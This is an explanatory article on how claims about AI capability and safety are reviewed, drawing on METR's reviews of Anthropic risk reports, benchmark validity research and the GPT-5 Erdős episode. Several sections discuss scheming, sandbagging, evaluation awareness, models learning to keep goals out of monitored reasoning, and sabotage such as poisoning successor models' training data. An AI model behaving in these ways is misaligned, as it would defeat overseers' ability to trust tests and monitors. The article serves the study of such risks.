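# Structured review of claims about AI systems: how capability and safety claims are checked

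## What a structured review of an AI claim is

In a structured review, reviewers check a claim by following stated steps, record their evidence and explain how they reached their verdict. Companies that build AI systems often make claims about them, such as that a model reasons like a graduate student or that nobody could use it to make a weapon. Customers, regulators and insurers act on such claims, but few of them could test a model themselves. A structured review gives them a verdict and the steps behind it, so a reader who doubts the verdict can find the step they dispute.

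Outside checks are needed mostly because the developer usually writes the claim, runs the tests and decides what the results mean. Most developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models describe their safety tests in model reports, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out, and outsiders often have little else to go on. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) liken this self-assessment to companies "checking their own homework" and give two reasons to distrust it. An honest developer may still fail to foresee how its system will cause harm in other people's hands. The developer also has a financial stake in the result, and its safety team may come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early when a launch date is near.

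People can show confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what they already believe, without any bad motive. Those who have spent months making a model work tend to read an ambiguous result as good news. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists both this bias and conflicted incentives among the things that can weaken a developer's argument for its own system.

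### Capability claims and safety claims

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can or cannot do. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, cites OpenAI's claim that its model GPT-4 showed "human-level performance" on graduate exams. A safety claim is a statement that the risk of harm from an AI system in a stated use is below some level. For example, Anthropic argued in 2025 that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR, an organisation that tests AI models and reviews developers' risk documents, gives this wording in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

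Capability claims and safety claims need different evidence. A few good demonstrations can establish that a model can do something. A safety claim covers everything that might go wrong in the stated use, including things nobody thought to test, so no single test result can establish it.

Some safety claims depend on a claim about capability. Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It reasoned that such harm would require both great stealth and an awareness of the model's own situation, and that the model lacked at least one of them. An argument like this depends on showing that a model lacks an ability, which is much harder than showing that it has one.

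### Evaluation and review

A review is a judgement about what a body of evidence shows. That evidence often includes evaluations, in the narrow sense of tests in which somebody gives a model tasks and records what it does.

METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report, a document in which a developer argues that the risk from its models is at a stated level. The section argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey on use of the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk, and Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations, led METR to agree that the risk was very low, but it concluded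 that the report had not established this. Evaluating the model could not have revealed that problem, because the fault was in the report's argument.

### The stages of a review

A full review has five stages, which this invented example illustrates. A software vendor tells a manufacturing company that its system "checks contracts as well as a lawyer". The company must decide whether to keep paying a lawyer to read its supply agreements.

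The reviewers first fix the exact claim and the decision it serves. "As well as a lawyer" could refer to a partner with a free afternoon or a trainee with ten minutes, and "contracts" could mean two-page forms. Stanford HAI recommends asking whether a claim concerns something directly measurable, such as arithmetic accuracy, or an abstraction, such as intelligence. "Legal judgement" is an abstraction, so the reviewers measure the share of harmful clauses found instead. They settle on the claim that, in supply agreements of the length the company signs, the system finds at least as many harmful clauses as a qualified lawyer with two hours per contract. Before they look at any results, they also write down what would count against this claim.

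Real claims often fail at this first step. The six people who reviewed the DeepMind argument found no definition of "severe harm" in it, so they had to supply their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether Google had used the argument in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as research. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or by the whole company of roughly 185,000 employees.

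Evidence tracing comes next: following the claim back, step by step, to the data, test or argument on which it rests. The contract vendor's brochure gives a score of 94 per cent for the system and 92 per cent for lawyers. Behind the brochure is a test on 300 contracts, each with one planted fault. The lawyers found 276 of the 300 faults. The system found 268, but it returned no answer at all on 15 contracts, and the vendor dropped those from the count. Out of 285 contracts, 268 is 94 per cent; out of 300 it is 89 per cent, and the lawyers are ahead. (On a sample this small, chance alone could produce either gap.)

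The reviewers then open the contracts and find that all 300 are non-disclosure agreements of four or five pages. A high score on short standard forms is weak evidence about performance on forty-page supply agreements. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

Tracing can also fail because a report leaves out details the reviewer needs. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared three unusually detailed model reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each contained useful details about its tests for chemical and biological misuse that the other two left out. A reviewer can ask the developer for a missing detail, or else record the gap and give a weaker verdict.

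In the third stage, adversarial testing, the reviewers search for evidence or arguments that would show the claim to be false. For the contract system, they write 40 supply agreements with hard-to-spot faults. In one, a definition on page 31 cancels the limit on liability on page 6. In another, everything written is correct, but the buyer's right to terminate is missing. The system finds 22 of the 40 faults and a lawyer finds 33. When reviewers test an argument instead of a product, they look for defeaters, which are specific unanswered doubts that would undermine one of its steps.

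Unlike a bridge or a drug, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), and this may change its behaviour. If the vendor's test contracts all named the parties "Company A" and "Company B", the system might have handled them differently from real ones, and the reviewers would want to repeat the test with realistic names. Sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test, matters most for claims of inability, because a low score shows that a model cannot do something only if the model performed as well as it could.

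Then the reviewers combine their judgements. The contract team consists of two lawyers, a statistician and a purchasing manager. Working alone, each writes down the probability that the claim is true and the reasons for it. The answers are 15, 20, 25 and 70 per cent. The average, about 33 per cent, would match nobody's opinion. When they compare reasons, they find that they disagreed about what the claim meant rather than about the evidence. The purchasing manager had in mind the overworked trainee who checks the agreements now, while the other three had in mind the qualified lawyer in the agreed wording.

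Writing judgements down before any discussion guards against groupthink, in which a group agrees too early because its members suppress dissenting views or never form them. The DeepMind reviewers took a similar precaution by each reading the argument independently and noting concerns before the joint analysis began.

Last, the reviewers report and revise. In the contract report, they give the agreed claim, the corrected count, the 40 new agreements and the range of opinions, and conclude that the evidence does not support dropping the lawyer for supply agreements. They also name the version of the system they tested, because the vendor may change it the following month. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to state explicit conditions and lapse when those conditions are no longer met. The claim may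 change too. METR published one review of the Anthropic section as first received and another that took into account the changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on the differences.

The stages do not run strictly in order. For example, a careful team would go back to the wording of the claim after seeing the purchasing manager's figure of 70 per cent.

### Where the stages come from

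Most of this began outside AI, and the practice of fixing the method in advance came from medicine. In 1979, Archie Cochrane complained in print that the medical profession had not organised a regularly updated critical summary of all the relevant randomised trials (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024, *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the Cochrane Handbook). The international network named after him dates from 1993 and produces systematic reviews, which try to collect all the evidence that meets preset criteria in order to answer one specific question.

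In *Starting a review*, another chapter of the handbook, Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) tell authors to publish a protocol first, so that knowledge of the results does not shape the question. The search may have to include unpublished work, because a study's results can affect whether it is published. Authors also decide in advance how they will rate each study's risk of bias. At least two people select the studies and extract the data independently, and Cochrane will not publish a review proposed by only one person.

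Medical review methods fit AI imperfectly. Cumpston and colleagues note that a full review often takes more than two years after its protocol is published. By then, an AI developer will probably have replaced the model being reviewed. Someone reviewing an AI claim may also have only one developer's tests to work with, while a medical reviewer can hope to find trials by several unconnected teams.

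A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from nuclear power, chemicals and offshore oil. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces it to a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Other industries, including railways, car manufacturing and aviation, have since adopted it. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) reviewed the practice in six British industries, including nuclear power, railways and civil aviation. They describe a shift from detailed rules to goals set by the regulator. The operator argues that it has met those goals, and independent assessors typically challenge the argument and the evidence.

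The operator therefore writes the case for its own installation, much as an AI developer does for its own model. *Safety cases*, guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator (ONR), leaves ownership of the case with the operator but requires the case to allow for independent review and clearly identify its own potential weaknesses. Sujan and colleagues report complaints that the safety case approach has at times encouraged box-ticking, and they found little evidence on how well it works. In June 2026 ONR replaced two older guides with one to remove complexity and duplication, according to its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026).

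The stage of combining judgements draws most on expert elicitation, the structured collection of expert opinions when data are scarce. Its best-known form is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and give their reasons, then see how their answers compare with everyone else's and confirm or revise them (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023, *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*). The rounds continue until the answers settle, the panel agrees or a fixed number of rounds is complete. Anonymity is meant to keep dominant personalities from swaying the group.

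### Confirmatory review and independent assessment

Reviews of AI claims differ most in whose evidence they use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) usefully distinguishes confirmatory from robustness assessments, though its account of outside scrutiny comes from companies that undergo it. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

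A confirmatory review checks the developer's evidence and reasoning. Reviewers may rerun the developer's tests, examine whether the tests measure the right thing, or follow the whole argument from results to conclusion. They can catch circular arguments, or arguments that treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But a reviewer who works only from documents learns how the designers intended the system to work, and may miss differences in how it actually runs.

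In a robustness assessment, outsiders apply methods of their own choosing, including attempts to break the model's safeguards. "Independent assessment" is the plainer name when they also gather evidence of their own. It can reveal dangers that the developer's tests would never have shown. It also takes more time and usually more hands-on access to the model, and the Forum warns that the quality of outside methods varies. (The Forum lists a third function, supplementation, in which outside experts help the developer's own team to design or run tests. That adds skill and labour, but it is not a check on a claim.)

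METR has done both kinds of work. Its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are largely confirmatory. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents METR's own assessment, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Nobody has the time or access to do every stage thoroughly, and specialists disagree about where the effort should go. Five options have serious support: tracing the measurement behind the claim, checking the developer's argument, trying to refute that argument, running independent tests, and asking a panel of experts.

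## Tracing a capability claim back to what was measured

Claims about AI systems often report a correct number but misdescribe what it measures. The contract vendor's 94 per cent was correct, but only for short non-disclosure agreements that the system had managed to process. People who want reviews to start with evidence tracing think most bad claims go wrong this way, when a test result is put into words.

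One reason to trace a claim first is that every later stage of a review takes the measurement for granted. A panel that estimates a risk from a mislabelled score may agree on the wrong figure. A team that spends a month trying to refute the claim that a model "reasons like a graduate student" will find that nobody has settled what would refute it. Tracing also requires little beyond documents and patience. It rarely needs access to the model, and it can settle a dispute outright.

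*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) suggests why the faults are so common. A political scientist who wants to measure democracy starts with a loose idea, narrows it to an explicit definition, builds an instrument to fit the definition, and then takes measurements. The paper argues that AI researchers tend to go straight from the loose idea to the instrument. Two people can then argue about whether a model "reasons" without noticing that they mean different things by the word.

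### Three questions and five kinds of validity

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), the research behind the Stanford HAI brief, proposes that a reviewer ask exactly what the claim is, what was tested, and why the test is evidence for the claim. It follows the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who held that people can validate only an inference from a test, not the test itself. The same score can therefore be good evidence for one claim and nearly worthless for another.

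The scheme's introductory example is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Suppose a model solves olympiad problems accurately, and somebody concludes that it can reason as well as a human expert. Salaudeen and colleagues would check that inference for five kinds of validity.

Content validity is how well a test covers the ability it is claimed to measure. Olympiad problems have short, complete statements, and contestants know that a solution exists. Much other reasoning starts from a vague question with missing facts, and an olympiad score provides no evidence about that kind of reasoning. Criterion validity is agreement with a standard that people already trust. A reviewer would ask whether models with higher olympiad scores also do better on, for example, established tests of common-sense reasoning.

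Construct validity, or measuring the right thing, has three parts in this scheme. The test should reflect the structure of the ability, including its component skills (structural validity). Scores should rise and fall with other measures of reasoning (convergent validity) and should not simply track something else, such as memory of published solutions (discriminant validity).

External validity is whether the result holds in other settings, such as the same mathematics in a different format. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the score. If developers focus on winning olympiad medals, they may neglect other kinds of reasoning.

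Not every claim needs equal work on all five. If the claim is only that the model solves olympiad problems, the reviewer mainly checks coverage and whether the result holds elsewhere. If it is that the model can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, a proven correlation between the two scores may be enough, even if nobody can define "mathematical reasoning". A claim about an abstract ability needs all five, and construct validity most of all. (Salaudeen and colleagues consider the step to linear algebra reasonable. That is a little generous, since the contest does not require university mathematics.)

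The test covers too few kinds of reasoning to support a claim about general reasoning. A reviewer can still state the widest claim that the score does support, which might be "solves well-posed competition problems at the level of a strong contestant".

### Following one score down

The second question, what somebody tested, can be surprisingly hard to answer from a headline figure. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, propose a reporting framework that places every score on a path with five levels:

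- the family, a group of related benchmarks (a benchmark is a set of test tasks with a scoring method);
- the composite, a named collection that combines several benchmarks, where there is one;
- the benchmark itself;
- the split, a part of the benchmark such as its algebra questions;
- the metric, the rule that turns answers into a score.

They trace the statement "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". The family is MATH, a group of mathematics benchmarks. The composite belongs to Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The benchmark is MATH-500, the split is advanced mathematics and the metric is accuracy. Written out, the claim is the much narrower one that GPT-5 answered 99.4 per cent of the advanced-mathematics questions in MATH-500 correctly, according to Artificial Analysis.

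Even the full path does not establish a single score. Elsewhere in the same paper, GPT-5's MATH-500 score is 98.9 per cent according to Artificial Analysis and 84.7 per cent according to another organisation, LLM Stats. Differences in setup probably explain the wider gap, but readers can seldom check. Of the 213 published GPT-5 results that Reuel and colleagues collected, 202 omitted at least one of two basic settings, the temperature (which controls randomness in the model's answers) and the maximum answer length.

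The framework is based on a review of 52 papers on evaluation practice, selected from 748 candidates under a preregistered plan. Two reviewers independently extracted and coded 730 recommendations from the papers. The team then refined the framework through interviews with 12 people (10 according to the abstract), including evaluators, engineers and policy staff. The team recruited them through its own contacts, and most were in North America. The framework therefore probably reflects what specialists ask for better than the needs of a hospital buyer or a regulator in a poorer country.

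Reuel and colleagues also applied the framework to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers had disclosed none of the basic settings, while the outsiders had disclosed 16.6 per cent of them on average.

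For 98 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where the team could compare scores from several organisations on the same metric, about half the comparisons (94 of 181) differed by more than its 5 per cent threshold. Some of those gaps will be due to chance, which the threshold does not account for. Others are too large to be chance. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Hugging Face reported 20.9 per cent for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8 per cent. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so a label that omits the size could produce such a gap without any mistake in the testing.

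### How often the tests themselves are weak

A perfectly documented score can still come from a poor test. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks to see how well their designers had linked each test to the ability it was meant to measure. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. The AI model GPT-4o mini narrowed those to 522, and 29 specialists checked these by hand and kept 445.

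One main reviewer coded each paper using a fixed set of questions about the tasks, the scoring, the conclusions and the ability the designers wanted to measure. Almost every paper had at least one weakness.

| Weakness | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No definition of the ability | 21.8% |
| A contested definition, among those that gave one | 47.8% |
| Tasks taken only from whatever data was easily available | 12.3% |
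| Tasks taken partly from such data | a further 27.0% |
| No complete real-world tasks | over 90% |
| No evidence that the test measures the ability | 46.6% |
| No statistical test or estimate of uncertainty | 84.0% |

Easily available test questions can mislead in ways that are hard to spot. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score is therefore poor evidence of how well it does arithmetic with large numbers. Good benchmarks can also become less reliable over time. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for its purpose, but models did markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data.

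These percentages are approximate, because agreement between two reviewers coding the same paper averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the tests that matter most for safety claims. The review is strong evidence that measurement faults are common, but it doesn't show that most bad claims fail at measurement, since a claim based on a weak benchmark can still be true. To show that, somebody would have to collect failed claims and sort them by cause.

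### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

One failed claim is easy to trace. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved questions, some central to their fields. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. He said they had all been open for decades. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) quotes the post, which Weil later deleted.

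Weil was amplifying a more careful post by Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI. Sellke had written that the ten problems were "listed as open", as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts. The list was a website run by another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, and "open" there meant that Bloom did not know of a solution. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". (The Decoder misquoted this as "misinterpretation", so quotations are worth tracing too.)

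Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney describe the test in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They gave GPT-5 a link to each problem or a screenshot of it, and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress, even though the website listed the problem as open. This was a test of literature search. Erdős and two colleagues posed problem 1043 in 1958, and the solution that GPT-5 located dates from 1961, so the problem had been open for about three years.

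The claim was that GPT-5 could solve problems that had defeated mathematicians, but the test was whether it could find solutions they had already published. The only links between the two were the word "open" and the word "found", which can mean either working out a solution or locating an existing one. An OpenAI researcher had already joked about this ambiguity on 11 October, writing that GPT-5 had solved a problem by realising that someone else had solved it 20 years before. The researcher later explained that the post was tongue-in-cheek, in a statement that the AI critic Gary Marcus quotes.

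The narrower claim holds up well. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations, and GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first attempt from a screenshot. Sawhney and Sellke never caught it inventing a reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. Such searches save effort. As a student, Sawhney spent time on problem 490 before finding a 1976 solution under the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős". GPT-5 also contributed one new idea, on problem 848. The two mathematicians settled that problem by combining the idea with suggestions from three online commenters.

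A reviewer could have caught the error by asking who considered the problems unsolved and writing to Bloom. This would have required no access to GPT-5 and very little mathematics.

The episode does not reflect what AI can do in mathematics now, since AI systems have since solved famous open problems. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists many of them, including Erdős's unit-distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Experts check such results directly, as a committee did in November 2026 for OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory.

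Reviewers still need to check whether a problem described as "open" was in fact open. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* treats its list as evidence about the kinds of claims people make, not as a definitive count of open problems that AI has solved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that headline results are also hard to compare because they rest on different mixtures of machine checking and human judgement.

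### From a score to an effect in the world

A test of a model alone is indirect evidence for claims about what people will achieve with it. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's immediate outputs, which benchmarks measure, from the longer-term results of using it, which depend on how people interpret the outputs and act on them.

Language models had done well on written biology tests, which suggested that they might help beginners with practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. Written tests don't measure handling equipment, noticing that something has gone wrong or knowing what to ask about it.

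A trial of this size can miss a modest effect, so the help may still have been useful. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which much stronger ones have since replaced. Trials of this kind are slow, so their results will often come out after a newer model has been released.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against choosing trial outcomes that are easy to score but cover only the part of the work that AI makes easier. For example, a team might find only that AI users write reports faster, yet conclude that they have become better analysts.

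### What government institutes agree on

Official guidance now reflects much of this thinking. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it shifted its focus to the science of evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight areas of agreement that followed a meeting in San Diego in late 2025. Evaluators should state what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, and report their uncertainty. They should also consider how systems perform in different languages and cultures.

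In 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* added detailed instructions for automated tests of language models. Evaluators should define the ability precisely, list what the definition excludes and justify their choice of tasks. They should keep complete logs and read samples, because a model may score well by finding the answers online. If an AI model grades the answers, people should check a representative sample of its grades.

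Evaluators often adjust their prompts to bring out a model's best performance. If they do this on the same questions used for the final score, the score will overstate the model's ability, as a student's would after practising on the actual exam paper. The Network considers this among the most common and consequential mistakes, and suggests tuning prompts on 70 to 80 per cent of the questions and holding back the rest for the final score.

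The guidance does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, trials with human users, or the interpretation of results. The governments have agreed on much more about how to produce a result than about what can be concluded from it. For instance, they have not settled whether every evaluation should start from a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm.

### Whether good measurement can settle safety

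The main objection to starting with measurement is that a valid score does not establish whether a model is safe. A reviewer may confirm that a test of hacking skill measures hacking skill, and that a model scores 60 per cent, without knowing whether 60 per cent is dangerous. That depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it and how much harm a society will accept. Reuel and colleagues concede that their framework does not address whether a score is good enough for safety. They also worry that developers will pass off thorough documentation as evidence of a rigorous test.

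For the gravest risks, some of the tools are missing as well. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the scheme of Salaudeen and colleagues to evidence that AI systems might escape human control. It leaves out criterion validity, because nobody has an accepted standard to compare the tests with. (It also omits consequential validity, since its subject is whether the claims are valid, not how society uses the tests.)

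Defenders of the measurement view can reply that safety arguments are largely built from capability claims. If the tests behind Google DeepMind's scheming argument did not measure stealth, careful reasoning from their results would not help. The problem with the staff survey in Anthropic's risk report was also one of measurement. Salaudeen and colleagues also account for safety in their advice on decisions, which is to settle how much risk is acceptable first and then demand stronger evidence when the possible harm is worse.

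The reply makes a good case for checking the measurements first, which takes little effort and can prevent a long argument about a number that doesn't mean what people assume, but a weaker case for stopping there. A safety argument may depend on access controls or monitoring as well as test scores, and it may leave out a danger that nobody wrote a test for. Somebody still has to check whether the conclusion follows, even when every measurement is sound.

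## Checking the developer's own argument and evidence

Supporters of confirmatory review want the developer to write down why its system is safe, so that outsiders can check whether each step follows. The developer is the natural author because it knows most about the system, including how it trained the model, what its staff use the model for and how closely it monitors the model's behaviour. An outsider who has only the finished model can discover little of this by testing it.

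A written argument also gives critics something definite to attack. A developer that publishes only test scores has not said what it infers from them. If it writes that the risk is low because the model fails at long tasks, critics could undo the argument with a few good demonstrations of the model completing such tasks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of Anthropic's periodic risk reports, but admits in *Anthropic Risk Report* to having been wrong, because the company revealed a lot that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming.

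METR has published five reviews of these reports (METR, *Updates*, 2026). The first, from October 2025, covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a pilot described as practice for duties the company might later have under its own safety policy. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes by itself, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic described nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or distorting decisions inside a major government.

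Anthropic supported its conclusion that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low with three general claims: the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work; it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks; and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Two Anthropic employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote an internal review, and METR saw a draft of it while preparing its own.

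One exchange from this first review is good evidence for the confirmatory approach. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs of bad intent. That works less well if training has taught the model to leave certain reasoning out of the text. METR asked how much training pressure of this kind Anthropic had applied, and Anthropic first replied that it was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked more closely at records it already had, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

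### How METR rates claims and grades faults

METR starts by picking out the main claims in the developer's argument. It rated 16 claims in the 2025 report and five in the section it reviewed in May 2026. It assesses them on three dimensions:

- adequacy of information: whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly, or has left gaps that it could easily fill;
- analytical rigour: whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether the developer is realistic about how strong its evidence is;
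- agreement: whether METR believes the claim, given the evidence in the report and from elsewhere.

METR then lists its disagreements and grades each one. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue adds real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the key conclusion, and a critical issue is likely to affect that conclusion.

The 2025 review contains a simple example of a minor issue. Anthropic had pointed out that Opus 4 was susceptible to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that the model reads. It took this as one sign of a limit on how complex a plan the model could carry out. METR answered that being easy to trick is barely evidence about ability. (A skilled accountant may still fall for a phishing email.)

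One significant issue concerned the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning. Anthropic had defended this for complex tasks, such as secretly ruining an experiment, but METR pointed out that keeping quiet about a goal may not be a complex task. A model could learn during training never to write such a goal down, and a monitor that found nothing suspicious would then offer little reassurance. METR "mostly" agreed with the claim, and still thought sabotage by this model was unlikely because its abilities were limited.

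Anthropic and METR exchanged several drafts over about two months. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version lists nine minor and three significant issues, some of them new. Much of the drop came from Anthropic fixing what METR had criticised, which is a benefit. But because METR helped improve the final report, it is a poor guide to how well Anthropic argues unaided.

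In spring 2026, METR addressed this problem by publishing its reviews of both the original and the revised text and recommending that readers use the review of the original. With both reviews, readers can see which faults the developer missed on its own and which it was willing to correct.

### Tests that the model may recognise

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR examined a similar argument about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

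The main disagreement was about Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests meant to reveal whether a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test looks the same in testing as one that always behaves well. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more like it.

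Reading the model's written reasoning is not enough to tell whether it recognised a test. In 2025 METR suggested that a model might learn to recognise tests during training and never need to mention it. In that case, a search for phrases such as "this looks like a test" would find nothing.

METR based its agreement partly on Opus 4.6's record in public use, as well as on the tests. By March the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic display of new abilities. METR said it would have been less confident without that record.

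Public use covers far more situations than any set of tests, and a model is less likely to mistake it for a test. A clean record in public use is therefore good evidence against frequent, visible faults. It is weaker evidence against rare sabotage, or against misbehaviour inside the company, where the public would not see it. The record also comes too late to help decide whether to release the model.

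### Sixteen members of staff

METR's May 2026 review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, is a clear case of evidence tracing applied to a safety claim. Anthropic's February argument about Opus 4.6 and automated research ran back through four steps:

1. The risk is very low because the model cannot fully automate research in the fields that matter.
2. Anthropic judges those fields by AI research, which it understands best and treats as an early sign of what models can do elsewhere.
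3. The model cannot automate AI research because it could not replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, even after three months of modest improvements to its tools.
4. It could not replace such a researcher because, in a survey, none of the participants believed that it could.

Anthropic relied mainly on the survey because models scored too high on most of its automated tests for the tests to distinguish between them. Sixteen staff members took part. On the question about replacing a researcher, the lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

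An employee who put the chance at 45 per cent would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 0.1 per cent. Sixteen such answers are compatible with almost any level of risk up to 50 per cent, so they don't show that the risk is very low. METR graded this as a significant issue and suggested adding an option for chances below 1 per cent or letting people write in any percentage.

METR graded the small number of participants as only a minor issue. That seems fair, because more participants would not have made the answers more precise. If 1,600 people had all chosen "below 50 per cent", readers would still not know whether they meant 45 per cent or nearly zero.

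The answers were also less uniform than Anthropic's summary suggested. Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

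One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR proposed a more accurate summary, which said that one participant did not answer directly and that the other 15, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50 per cent. METR treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review, but dropped it from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

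Anthropic contacted only the five, although some of the other 11 might also have misunderstood the question or changed their minds on reflection. A follow-up of this kind can lower the estimate of risk but can hardly raise it. People may also feel more pressure in a direct conversation than on a form. METR graded this concern as minor because it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

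The form's wording may have influenced staff's answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy, and staff read in its opening line that their answers were a main input to ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR, which had run randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, also doubted that people can judge such things accurately. It most doubted that staff could predict the best possible performance of a model they had barely used.

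Two significant issues were unrelated to the survey. One was that Anthropic had not argued for the second step of its argument, that AI research would become automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was likely, but wanted evidence such as comparisons between models and human experts in several sciences. It did not investigate the question deeply because it lacked expertise in weapons and cybersecurity.

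METR also objected that research could become dangerously fast without full automation. AI systems might do all the programming, run every experiment and analyse the results, while people choose only the overall direction. AI progress could then accelerate enormously, even if a survey correctly found that the model could not replace a researcher.

### Why METR accepted the conclusion anyway

The updated review rated Anthropic's five main claims as follows.

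| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
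| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |
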